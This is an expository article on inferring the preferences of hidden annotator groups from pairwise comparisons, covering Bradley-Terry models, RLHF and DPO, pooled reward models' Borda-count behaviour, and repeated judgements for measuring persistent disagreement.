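# Learning the preferences of hidden annotator groups from pairwise comparisons

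## Pairwise comparisons, choice models and hidden types

Developers often train language models on human judgements in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices they fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a number meant to track how much people would like it. They then adjust the language model until it produces answers with high numbers. The usual fitting method treats all the judges as having the same preferences, but often they don't. Some people want short answers and others want thorough ones, and they can disagree much more deeply on moral or political questions. If the dataset doesn't record which group each judge belongs to, the groups' preferences have to be inferred from the pattern of choices. Researchers in economics, operations research and voting theory faced this problem long before language models existed,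 and their main tool for it is the mixture of choice models.

### From comparisons to rewards

Pairwise comparisons have practical advantages over marks out of ten or written rules. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can explain what makes it acceptable. Comparisons also fit existing probability models of choice, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one reason for their lasting popularity. A typical record contains a prompt, the response that the annotator (the person judging) preferred, and the one they rejected.

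The standard probability model for such records is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. It gives each item i a positive score wᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

Suppose a person's scores for three answers to one prompt are (3, 1, 1). The person picks answer 1 over either of the others with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4, and is equally likely to pick 2 or 3 when comparing those two. The same person may choose differently if asked again. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some two dozen ways of deriving the BTL formula. In one of them, each answer has a fixed value for the person, plus a new random error each time the person looks at it, and the person picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, this gives the BTL formula exactly.

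Now write rᵢ for the natural logarithm of wᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by wᵢ gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This r is what machine-learning researchers call a reward, so a reward is simply the logarithm of a BTL score. The person above has rewards (log 3, 0, 0), or about (1.10, 0, 0).

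A language model can produce far too many answers for each to have a score of its own. Developers therefore have a neural network compute the reward r(x, y) from the text of a prompt x and an answer y. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common design: a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training makes the recorded picks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

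−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. A record on which the network gives both answers the same reward costs log 2, about 0.69. A gap of 1.10 in the right direction lowers the cost to 0.29, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 1.39.

Only differences between rewards enter these formulas, so adding 100 to the rewards of all three answers leaves every probability unchanged. Adding a constant to the rewards multiplies the scores by a constant, so the scores (3, 1, 1) and (30, 10, 10) describe the same person. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ for each prompt. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains, statisticians usually pick a convention, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero. The missing zero point does no harm when one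 trains a single model, but it makes comparing people difficult. Each person's rewards have their own constant, so we cannot tell from the picks whether an answer worth 1.10 to one person leaves that person more satisfied than an answer worth 0 leaves someone else.

### From rewards to a language model

Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then collect comparisons of its outputs and fit the reward model. In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward the ones that score well. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence of the new model from the model it started from (the *reference model*). The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities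 have moved from the reference model's. Without the penalty, training could push the language model toward kinds of answers that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

This problem has an exact solution. If π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, the best model π* satisfies

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model produces each of the three answers a third of the time, and the rewards are (log 3, 0, 0). With β = 1 the best model produces them with probabilities (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), in proportion to the BTL scores. With β = 1/2 the scores enter squared and the probabilities become (9/11, 1/11, 1/11). A weaker penalty turns a moderate preference into something close to a fixed habit, and Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the reward can grow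 in the same way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards, which is all the BTL model needs. The result is a BTL model in which the language model's own probabilities replace the rewards. Developers can fit it directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods are no longer equivalent when the reference model strongly favors the rejected answers. Either way, DPO still assumes that a single reward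 function underlies all the annotators' choices.

Some training needs no human preferences. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers used only prompts whose answers a program can check, so they had no reward model to train. *Rufus-Air* (2026) still includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a reward model, but its developers used an existing, openly available one. Whatever mix of preferences shaped that reward model also shapes the new language model. Programs can check sums and code, but they are much less useful for questions of tone, tact or values, where people have the most room to disagree.

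### Rankings, and some history

Annotators sometimes see more than two answers at once. The multinomial logit (MNL) model extends the BTL formula to a choice from any set: a person picks item i with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of all the scores in the set. Repeating the choice among whatever is left produces a full ranking, and the resulting model of rankings carries the name Plackett-Luce. Under it the order i, then j, then k has probability

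wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ + wₖ) × wⱼ/(wⱼ + wₖ).

With scores (3, 1, 1), the order 1, 2, 3 has probability 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10. Answer 1 ranks above answer 2 in three of the six possible orders, with probabilities 3/10, 3/10 and 3/20. These sum to 3/4, which is also the BTL probability that answer 1 beats answer 2, so the same scores describe both pairwise comparisons and rankings.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea of noisy comparison in 1927, and a year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the BTL formula to rate chess players. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, possibly without knowing of Zermelo's paper. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The economist Daniel McFadden then built the MNL model into a forecasting tool.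 He recalls in Access Magazine that it predicted 6.3 percent of work trips would be on San Francisco's new rail system, compared with an official forecast of about 15 percent and an actual share of 6.2 percent in 1975.

### Hidden types

Luce's axiom is reasonable for one person with settled tastes but can fail badly for a population. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives an example with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. The population splits evenly between any two of the three. An MNL model that matches those splits must give all three the same score, so it predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time when all three are offered. We would expect the pony to keep its half and the bicycles to share the rest.

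Two groups, each obeying the MNL model, are enough to correct the prediction. If half the population scores the pony far above either bicycle and the other half scores both bicycles far above the pony, every pair still splits evenly, but in the three-way choice the pony gets almost exactly 1/2 and each bicycle almost exactly 1/4.

This is a *mixture model*. It divides the population into a small number of *hidden types*, each a group of people who share one set of scores. An annotator belongs to type a with probability qₐ, the type's *mixing weight*, and judges according to that type's choice model. The weights sum to one. The types are called hidden because the dataset does not record them, though annotators may know their own preferences.

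In a small example with the same three answers, answer 1 is short, answer 2 is thorough and answer 3 is neither. Half of the population is type A and has the earlier person's scores, (3, 1, 1). The other half is type B and has scores (1, 3, 1).

It helps to describe a type by its expected outcomes as well as by its scores. Record a comparison of i with j as +1 if i wins and −1 if j wins. The average outcome for a given type is then the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss,

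(wᵢ − wⱼ) / (wᵢ + wⱼ),

a number between −1 and +1. The list of these numbers over all the compared pairs is the *type profile*. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, work with the same list under the opposite sign convention.

| Pair | Type A: chance that the first answer wins | Type A profile | Type B: chance that the first answer wins | Type B profile | Average over the population |
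|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (2, 3) | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

So type A has the profile (1/2, 1/2, 0) and type B has (−1/2, 0, 1/2). A profile contains the same information as the scores, because an entry P corresponds to a score ratio of (1 + P)/(1 − P). For example, an entry of 1/2 corresponds to the ratio of 3 to 1.

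### Anonymous and same-annotator comparisons

How much anyone can learn about the types depends heavily on whether the data show which judgements came from the same person. *Anonymous* data don't, so for the three pairs they reveal only the last column of the table, the profiles averaged with the mixing weights. For the pair (1, 2) that average is zero, just as it would be if nobody had a preference. McFadden made the general point about Thurstone's model that one person who draws a new set of tastes before every choice is formally equivalent to many people with fixed but different tastes who choose once each. He welcomed this equivalence because it let economists interpret random-looking choices as those of consistent people, but it is an obstacle to finding hidden types.

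*Same-annotator* data record which judgements came from the same person. Suppose a person in the example picks answer 2 over answer 1. Three quarters of type B would make that choice, but only a quarter of type A, so this person is of type B with probability 3/4. The probability that they then pick answer 2 over answer 3 is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 11/16. For a person who first picked answer 1, it is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 9/16. The two probabilities would be equal if everyone shared the same scores and errors were independent from one judgement to the next. Here they differ because there are two types, but anonymous data show only their average, 5/8.

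Keeping the link requires only a random ID number for each annotator. (If the types themselves were recorded, one could fit a separate BTL model to each group.) But the usual record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, with no field for an ID. This omission seems harmless if annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth, as Halpern and colleagues find that standard methods assume.

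Oh and Shah use data in the same-annotator form. Each annotator has a row with one entry per pair in the study, which is +1, −1, or 0 if the annotator did not see that pair. In the sign convention of the table, the row (−1, 0, +1) means that the annotator preferred answer 2 to answer 1, did not compare 1 with 3, and preferred 2 to 3. Oh and Shah assume that a person's judgements are independent given the person's type. They add that this effectively holds even if each person judges every pair from a single complete ranking, as long as the pairs are distinct. That is true for pairs with no item in common, but not for pairs that share an item. For example, under the Plackett-Luce model a type A annotator ranks answer 2 above both of the others with probability 1/5, while independent judgements would give 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

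The task is to recover the scores (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), and the mixing weights of one half each, from such rows without type labels. The data determine each type's scores only up to a common factor. They also don't determine which type is "A" and which is "B", because swapping the names changes nothing in the data. Fang and colleagues call mixtures of this kind notoriously difficult to analyse. Oh and Shah's method first estimates the profiles and the mixing weights from the rows, then turns each profile into scores.

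## What one reward model learns from a mixed population

A *pooled reward model* is a single reward model fitted to everyone's judgements together, ignoring the annotators' types. In the running example, half of the population has the scores (3, 1, 1) and half has (1, 3, 1). Overall, answers 1 and 2 tie, and each beats answer 3 with probability 5/8.

A BTL model with scores (5, 5, 3) gives exactly these probabilities, since 5/(5 + 5) = 1/2 and 5/(5 + 3) = 5/8. Because the fit is perfect, collecting more comparisons would never reveal that nobody in the population has these scores. They describe people who have no preference between the short answer and the thorough one, and a population made up entirely of such people would produce the same anonymous data.

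The difference affects any language model trained on the rewards. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time, the trained model gives the answers with probabilities (5/13, 5/13, 3/13). A type A user gets the short answer 38 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent from a model trained on type A's rewards alone.

### When no single set of scores fits

The fit is perfect because the example is symmetric. Under a BTL model, odds are ratios of scores, so the odds that 1 beats 2, multiplied by the odds that 2 beats 3, must equal the odds that 1 beats 3. If the two types stay the same but type A makes up three quarters of the population, answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability 5/8, 2 beats 3 with probability 9/16, and 1 beats 3 with probability 11/16. The first two odds are 5/3 and 9/7, which multiply to about 2.14, but the third is 2.2, so no scores can produce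 all three probabilities. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues use an equivalent test in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) to prove that a mixture of BTL models need not be a BTL model.

That mismatch is tiny, but three types can produce a much larger one. Suppose three equally common types give three answers the scores (100, 10, 1), (1, 100, 10) and (10, 1, 100). Two of the three types strongly prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so across the population each of these preferences holds about 61 percent of the time. The best-fitting BTL model scores all three answers equally and predicts 50 percent for every pair.

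### The Borda count

Fitting one reward model to a mixed population returns a set of rewards even when no single set is right. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's type. It shows that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a term taken from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it wins when a random annotator compares it with a random alternative.

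The argument is short. Let p(a, c) be the share of the population's judgements that favour a over c, and let D(c) be the probability of drawing answer c when the developer samples answers to compare. At the best fit, a small change in any one answer's reward no longer lowers the training cost. Writing out that condition for answer a gives

Σ D(c) · σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ D(c) · p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the answers c. The right side is the Borda count of a. The left side is the overall win rate that the model predicts for a. Fitting therefore makes every answer's overall win rate correct, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. The left side rises with r(a) and depends on nothing else about a, so a higher Borda count must come with a higher reward.

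Shirali and colleagues show that DPO behaves the same way, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Relative to the reference model, it raises the probability of the answers with the highest Borda counts the most. Both results assume unlimited data and a model that can give any answer any reward. A real network infers rewards from text, so it follows the rule only approximately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average reward (with each type weighted by its mixing weight) if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The two rankings can differ when a minority has much more at stake. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, nine tenths of the population slightly prefer the second of two answers (a reward of 1 against 0.5), while the other tenth find it offensive (−10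 against 0.5). The second answer has an average reward of −0.1, well below the first answer's 0.5, but it wins about 56 percent of comparisons, so the pooled model ranks it first.

The average may not always be the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count gives extremes less weight. Also, a large BTL reward gap shows only that someone chooses consistently, which may or may not mean that they care a lot. However, the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by marking down a strong rival to their favourite.

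### The ranking depends on the alternatives

More strangely, the Borda count depends on D, the mix of answers the developer happened to sample. This makes no difference in the running example, because the BTL fit there is exact. To show the effect, we can add two answers. Answer 4 is very thorough, and type A scores it 1 while type B scores it 9. Answer 5 is very short, and type A scores it 9 while type B scores it 1.

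| Opponent | Win rate of answer 1 (short) | Win rate of answer 2 (thorough) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer 3 (neither) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Answer 4 (very thorough) | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| Answer 5 (very short) | 0.375 | 0.425 |

The pooled model ranks answer 1 above answer 2 if the developer samples answer 4 more often than answer 5, and reverses that order if answer 5 is more common. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and answers 1 and 2 still tie when compared directly.

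The direction is also surprising, because very thorough alternatives help the short answer. Type B likes answer 4 so much that answers 1 and 2 usually lose to it (they win 10 and 25 percent of the time), which hides much of type B's preference for answer 2 over answer 1. Type A likes answer 4 less, so its preference for answer 1 over answer 2 is clearer in their win rates against answer 4, which are 75 and 50 percent.

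Stronger preferences make the ranking more fragile. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, type A gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third answer's share of the samples from 2 to 4 percent swaps the first two answers in the ranking. Shirali and colleagues also describe a population split equally between people who strongly prefer long summaries, people who strongly prefer short ones, and people who slightly prefer medium ones. The pooled ranking puts medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average reward and win only about 50.3 percent of their comparisons with either long or short ones.

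To see whether this happens with real opinions, the same team took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and treated respondents' political leanings as their types. They estimated each group's rewards from its answers and found that a different sampling mix could reorder the options for 306 questions, or 20 percent. For 136 of those, the top option changed. In half of the cases, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough. These are multiple-choice questions, and the team calculated the pairwise win rates from a choice model instead of observing them. The result suggests that the problem is fairly common, but it doesn't show how often it affects reward models for chatbots.

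### Why anonymous data cannot reveal the average

Anonymous comparisons don't contain the information needed to learn the average reward, which a developer might prefer to the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues aim to learn the average reward, partly because they prove that only weighted sums of the types' rewards give a ranking that doesn't depend on each type's arbitrary zero point.

A method that sees only anonymous comparisons can't always determine which answer has the higher average reward. In one population, a third of the people pick answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 9/10, and everyone else picks it with probability 3/10, so answer 1 wins exactly half of the time overall. The reward gap between the answers is log 9, about 2.20, for the first group and log(3/7), about −0.85, for the second, so the average gap is about 0.17 in favour of answer 1. In a second population with the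 answers swapped, the average gap favours answer 2, but answer 1 still wins exactly half of the time. The method must rank the answers the same way in both populations, although the correct rankings are opposite.

Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any number of answers and any continuous choice model. In one proof, they take an arbitrary population, multiply everyone's rewards by, say, 1,000, and add indifferent people until the original members are only one in a thousand. The average reward is unchanged, but at least 999 in every 1,000 judgements are now coin flips. Larger factors bring the data as close to pure coin flips as we like, whatever ranking the average reward implies, so no method can be sure of beating a random guess with a fixed amount of data. This proof relies on a few people with enormous rewards, but ruling them out would not solve the problem, because the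 pair of populations above doesn't rely on such people. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a version of the impossibility result for people who choose without randomness.

### What a second judgement adds

The situation improves if the developer knows that two judgements came from the same person. Write Δ for one person's reward gap between two answers and Δ̄ for the average gap over the population. The win rate in the data is the average of σ(Δ), but DPO in effect treats it as σ(Δ̄). These differ because σ is curved. A standard Taylor expansion gives a better approximation:

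average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ).

The new term depends on the variance of the gap, which measures how much people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class that covers most practical learning methods can reliably find this variance from anonymous data. They instead estimate it in four steps from pairs of judgements by the same person.

1. Train an extra model to predict how likely it is that one randomly chosen person makes two given choices.
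2. Ask this model about the same choice twice. If p is a person's probability of making the choice, the output J₁ is the population average of p².
3. Ask about the choice and its opposite. The output J₂ is the average of p(1 − p), so J₁ + J₂ is the average of p, and the variance of p is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².
4. Divide by σ′(Δ̄)², which approximately converts the variance of p into the variance of the reward gap.

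For answers 1 and 3 in the running example, p is 3/4 for type A and 1/2 for type B. This gives J₁ = 13/32 and J₂ = 7/32, so the variance of p is 1/64. The pooled fit gives a reward gap of log(5/3), or 0.51. Solving the corrected equation gives about 0.55, which matches the true average gap of (log 3)/2.

Preferences in this example are mild, and the approximation gets worse as people disagree more. The corrected "probability" can turn negative, so the loss needs a floor to keep its logarithm defined. Shirali and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle and three types of annotator who preferred different parts of the circle. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle type's answers, while the corrected version, like the average reward, favoured answers near the other two types' ideals. The corrected version came closer to the best model when they made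 the correction stronger than the theory recommends. The method still produces one model for everyone and does not recover each type's separate scores.

If every type judges every pair, the unanimous cases are enough to find the average exactly. In the running example, with one judge of each type, all the judges prefer answer 1 to answer 3 with probability 3/8, and all prefer answer 3 with probability 1/8. The odds are 3 to 1, and log 3 divided by the number of types is the true average gap. This method discards all disagreements. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that finds the true average must do the same.

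They also tested this approach with Llama-3-8B on conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, relabeled by three simulated annotator types who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9 percent. For DPO the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 percent. Ignoring the types lowered agreement by about four percentage points in both cases, a fairly modest loss, though real disagreements may be less tidy than simulated ones about length.

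### Contested pairs in real datasets

In theory, a pooled reward model should at least give similar rewards to two answers when the population is evenly split between them. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do this. They used two datasets that kept each annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators who scored each answer from 1 to 5. They called a pair contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent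 of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Among the contested pairs sampled for reading, answer length was the most common cause of disagreement. It played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

The team then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, with the annotators' labels merged by averaging or voting. Its predicted scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. The difference was 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps for contested pairs as similar to those for agreed ones.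 That seems a little strong for this model, since 1.22 is about halfway between the figures for agreed pairs and ties, but the model is certainly not treating contested pairs as ties.

In a second, more damaging test, the team used the size of the reward gap to guess which pairs had significant preferences on both sides, treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair, so random guessing gives 0.5. All the reward models that output a single number scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two large public models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made almost no difference.

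This is consistent with the Borda result, which assumes unlimited data about every answer. A reward model has to score a new pair using general features of the text. If it has learned that people usually like detail, but not when they disagree about it, it may confidently favour a detailed answer even where opinion is divided.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

One response is to have the reward model predict the disagreement as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

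Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the answer.

They tried it on the original HH-RLHF data, where some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The models weren't told which question an annotator had answered. To measure hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in reward due to differences between the answers' means. For the normal version, this was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. So the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

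Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The team compared safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. The list-based version did so 32 percent of the time when it ranked answers by their mean reward, but only 13 percent when it ranked them by the bottom 1 percent of each distribution. With the second method, the list-based version's accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66 percent, two points below the ordinary model's.

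The normal version did less well on real disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that it reached an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred answer only 53 and 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 and 68 percent for an ordinary BTL reward model. They improved it by using ties and the strength of each preference, and by allowing for people's tendency to rate similar answers alike. These changes restored the accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.62 and 0.58. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores reached an AUROC of 0.65, which is better than chance but still weak.

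Comparisons alone may not determine the spreads. In the running example, wide distributions for answers 1 and 2 with a narrow one for answer 3 fit the anonymous data as well as the reverse. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the probabilities. To fix this, they add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, recording whether it clears a low and a high standard of quality. The probabilities of clearing the two standards give two equations, which are enough to find the answer's mean and standard deviation.

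In practice they took these labels from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as judge. When they trained on MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 73 percent without the extra labels to between 78 and 82 percent with them. An ordinary BTL model scored 72 percent. But on another benchmark, PPE-P, the ordinary model scored 59 percent and the version with labels from a reward model scored 56. The extra labels also add an outside model's assessment of each answer, so the gains on RewardBench may come more from that information than from a better account of disagreement.

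In the same experiments, Fang and colleagues trained BTL models on either the share of annotators who preferred each answer or the majority's choice alone. Training on shares produced smaller reward gaps, as the theory predicts. But a small gap could mean either that people disagree strongly or that nobody has a strong preference. These experiments are more recent than the comparison between contested and agreed pairs, but they don't repeat it.

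Another approach replaces the single reward model with a small collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) requires the share of the collection favouring an answer to match the share of annotators who favour it. It proves that the average error can be kept within ε with a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε, so a modest number can be enough. Such a collection preserves the disagreement that pooling erases, but matching the shares doesn't identify the types. In the running example, the collection only has to reproduce the shares 1/2, 5/8 and 5/8. Reward functions sampled from a population in which everyone has the scores (5, 5, 3) would do that just as well as ones sampled from types A and B.

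## Telling stable group differences from noise and forced choices

If two answers each win half of their comparisons with each other, the annotators may all be unsure and choosing almost at random. They may instead belong to two camps, each certain of its choice, or they may have no preference and pick one only because the form requires it. Anonymous forced choices look identical in all three cases, but a developer would want to average out the noise in the first, serve the camps separately in the second, and avoid treating the choices as preferences in the third.

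### What an even split leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, make this precise without assuming the BTL model or any other formula for choices. They consider one pair of answers at a time. Each annotator has a stable type z, which can be anything lasting about the person, and the number of types need not be finite. The annotator's underlying response is +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second, or 0 for a tie, an abstention or a refusal to compare. Let a(z) be the probability that type z responds 0, and let m(z) be the type's average response, which is its type-profile entry for this pair. Three numbers then describe the population:

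- the aggregate preference μ, which is the average of m(z);
- the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of m(z) across people;
- the non-binary mass α, which is the average of a(z).

Persistent disagreement measures how far people's average responses differ, so one person's wavering does not add to it.

When the form has no tie option, the model assumes that an annotator whose response is 0 flips a fair coin. The coin favours neither answer, so the first answer wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. A developer can work out μ from the win rate, but learns very little about τ and α. Someone who responds 0 with probability a(z) cannot have an average response further from zero than 1 − a(z). Since m(z) lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so m(z)² ≤ 1 − a(z). Averaging over the population gives

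|μ| ≤ 1 − α and τ + μ² ≤ 1 − α.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that any non-negative τ and α within these limits occur in some population with the same win rate. For an even split, τ and α can be any non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. The table compares the three extreme cases with pair (1, 2) of the running example.

| Population | μ | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
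|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two certain camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Running example, pair (1, 2) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

More anonymous data would not help, because any test that uses only such data to tell two of these populations apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

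### Asking the same person twice

The last column of the table suggests a way forward, which is to show some annotators the same pair again. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for one person's two choices, each +1 or −1. If the choices are independent given the person's type, the average of Y₁Y₂ for type z is m(z)². Over the whole population it is therefore the average of m(z)², which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting μ² leaves

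τ = average of Y₁Y₂ − μ²,

which is the covariance of the two choices.

The product Y₁Y₂ is +1 when the choices agree and −1 when they don't, so they disagree with probability (1 − E[Y₁Y₂])/2. This equals (1 − μ² − τ)/2 when the same person makes both choices. When two randomly chosen people make one choice each, it equals (1 − μ²)/2 because their types are independent. The two probabilities differ by τ/2.

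For pair (1, 2), type A has m = 1/2 and type B has m = −1/2, so μ = 0 and τ = 1/4. Two different annotators disagree half of the time. An annotator picks their type's favourite with probability 3/4, so when asked twice they contradict themselves with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The difference between these two rates is 1/8, which is half of the persistent disagreement τ. For pair (1, 3) the types differ less, and τ is 1/16. This is four times the variance that Shirali and colleagues' method found for the same pair, because m runs from −1 to 1 whereas a probability runs from 0 to 1.

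Repeating a comparison cannot distinguish people who are unsure from people who have no preference, since both contradict themselves half of the time. A tie option can, because the share of annotators who choose it is α if they choose it whenever their response is 0. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated comparisons and a tie option to find all three numbers.

The experiments tested the theory only on synthetic data, generated from the constructions in the proofs. The simulated pairs were noisy, persistently divided or lacking a preference, and all three kinds had the same win rates. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance at telling them apart. Adding repeats identified the divided pairs but did not separate the other two kinds, while a tie option identified the pairs without a preference but did not separate noise from division.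 Only repeats and a tie option together reliably identified all three kinds.

In the running example, about 60 people would have to judge pair (1, 2) twice for the estimate of τ to be two standard errors above zero, even if μ were known exactly. If the developer has to estimate μ, the square of that estimate is too high on average, which makes the estimate of τ too low. With 20 anonymous choices, τ is underestimated by 0.05 on average, a fifth of its true value in this example.

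### Memory and mood

The covariance formula assumes that a person's repeated judgement depends only on their tastes, but people also remember their first choice. Suppose everyone is equally likely to pick either answer at first, and half of them remember their choice and repeat it to be consistent, while the rest choose at random again. On average, people then contradict themselves a quarter of the time, so the formula gives τ = 1/2. This is twice the value in the running example, even though the population has no persistent disagreement. A habit of picking the answer on the left has the same effect if the answers appear in the same order both times.

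Passing moods can also be mistaken for stable preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's state shifts their labels systematically during a session. If so, two judgements made within the same half hour by a tired annotator would share a temporary influence that the formula counts as persistent. Waiting a week between judgements reduces the effects of both memory and mood, but it also gives people time to change their minds.

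### How consistent real annotators are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind for chatbot answers. People compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, where one answer used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of cases. This rate was 74 percent where they had originally called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better.

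If repeats were independent, someone who picked their favourite 80 percent of the time would agree with themselves 68 percent of the time, the same as the overall rate. The annotators in the running example, who pick their favourite 75 percent of the time, would agree with themselves 62.5 percent of the time, so the example's noise level is plausible. However, each participant judged answers to their own questions, so self-disagreement can't be compared with disagreement between people, and τ remains unknown.

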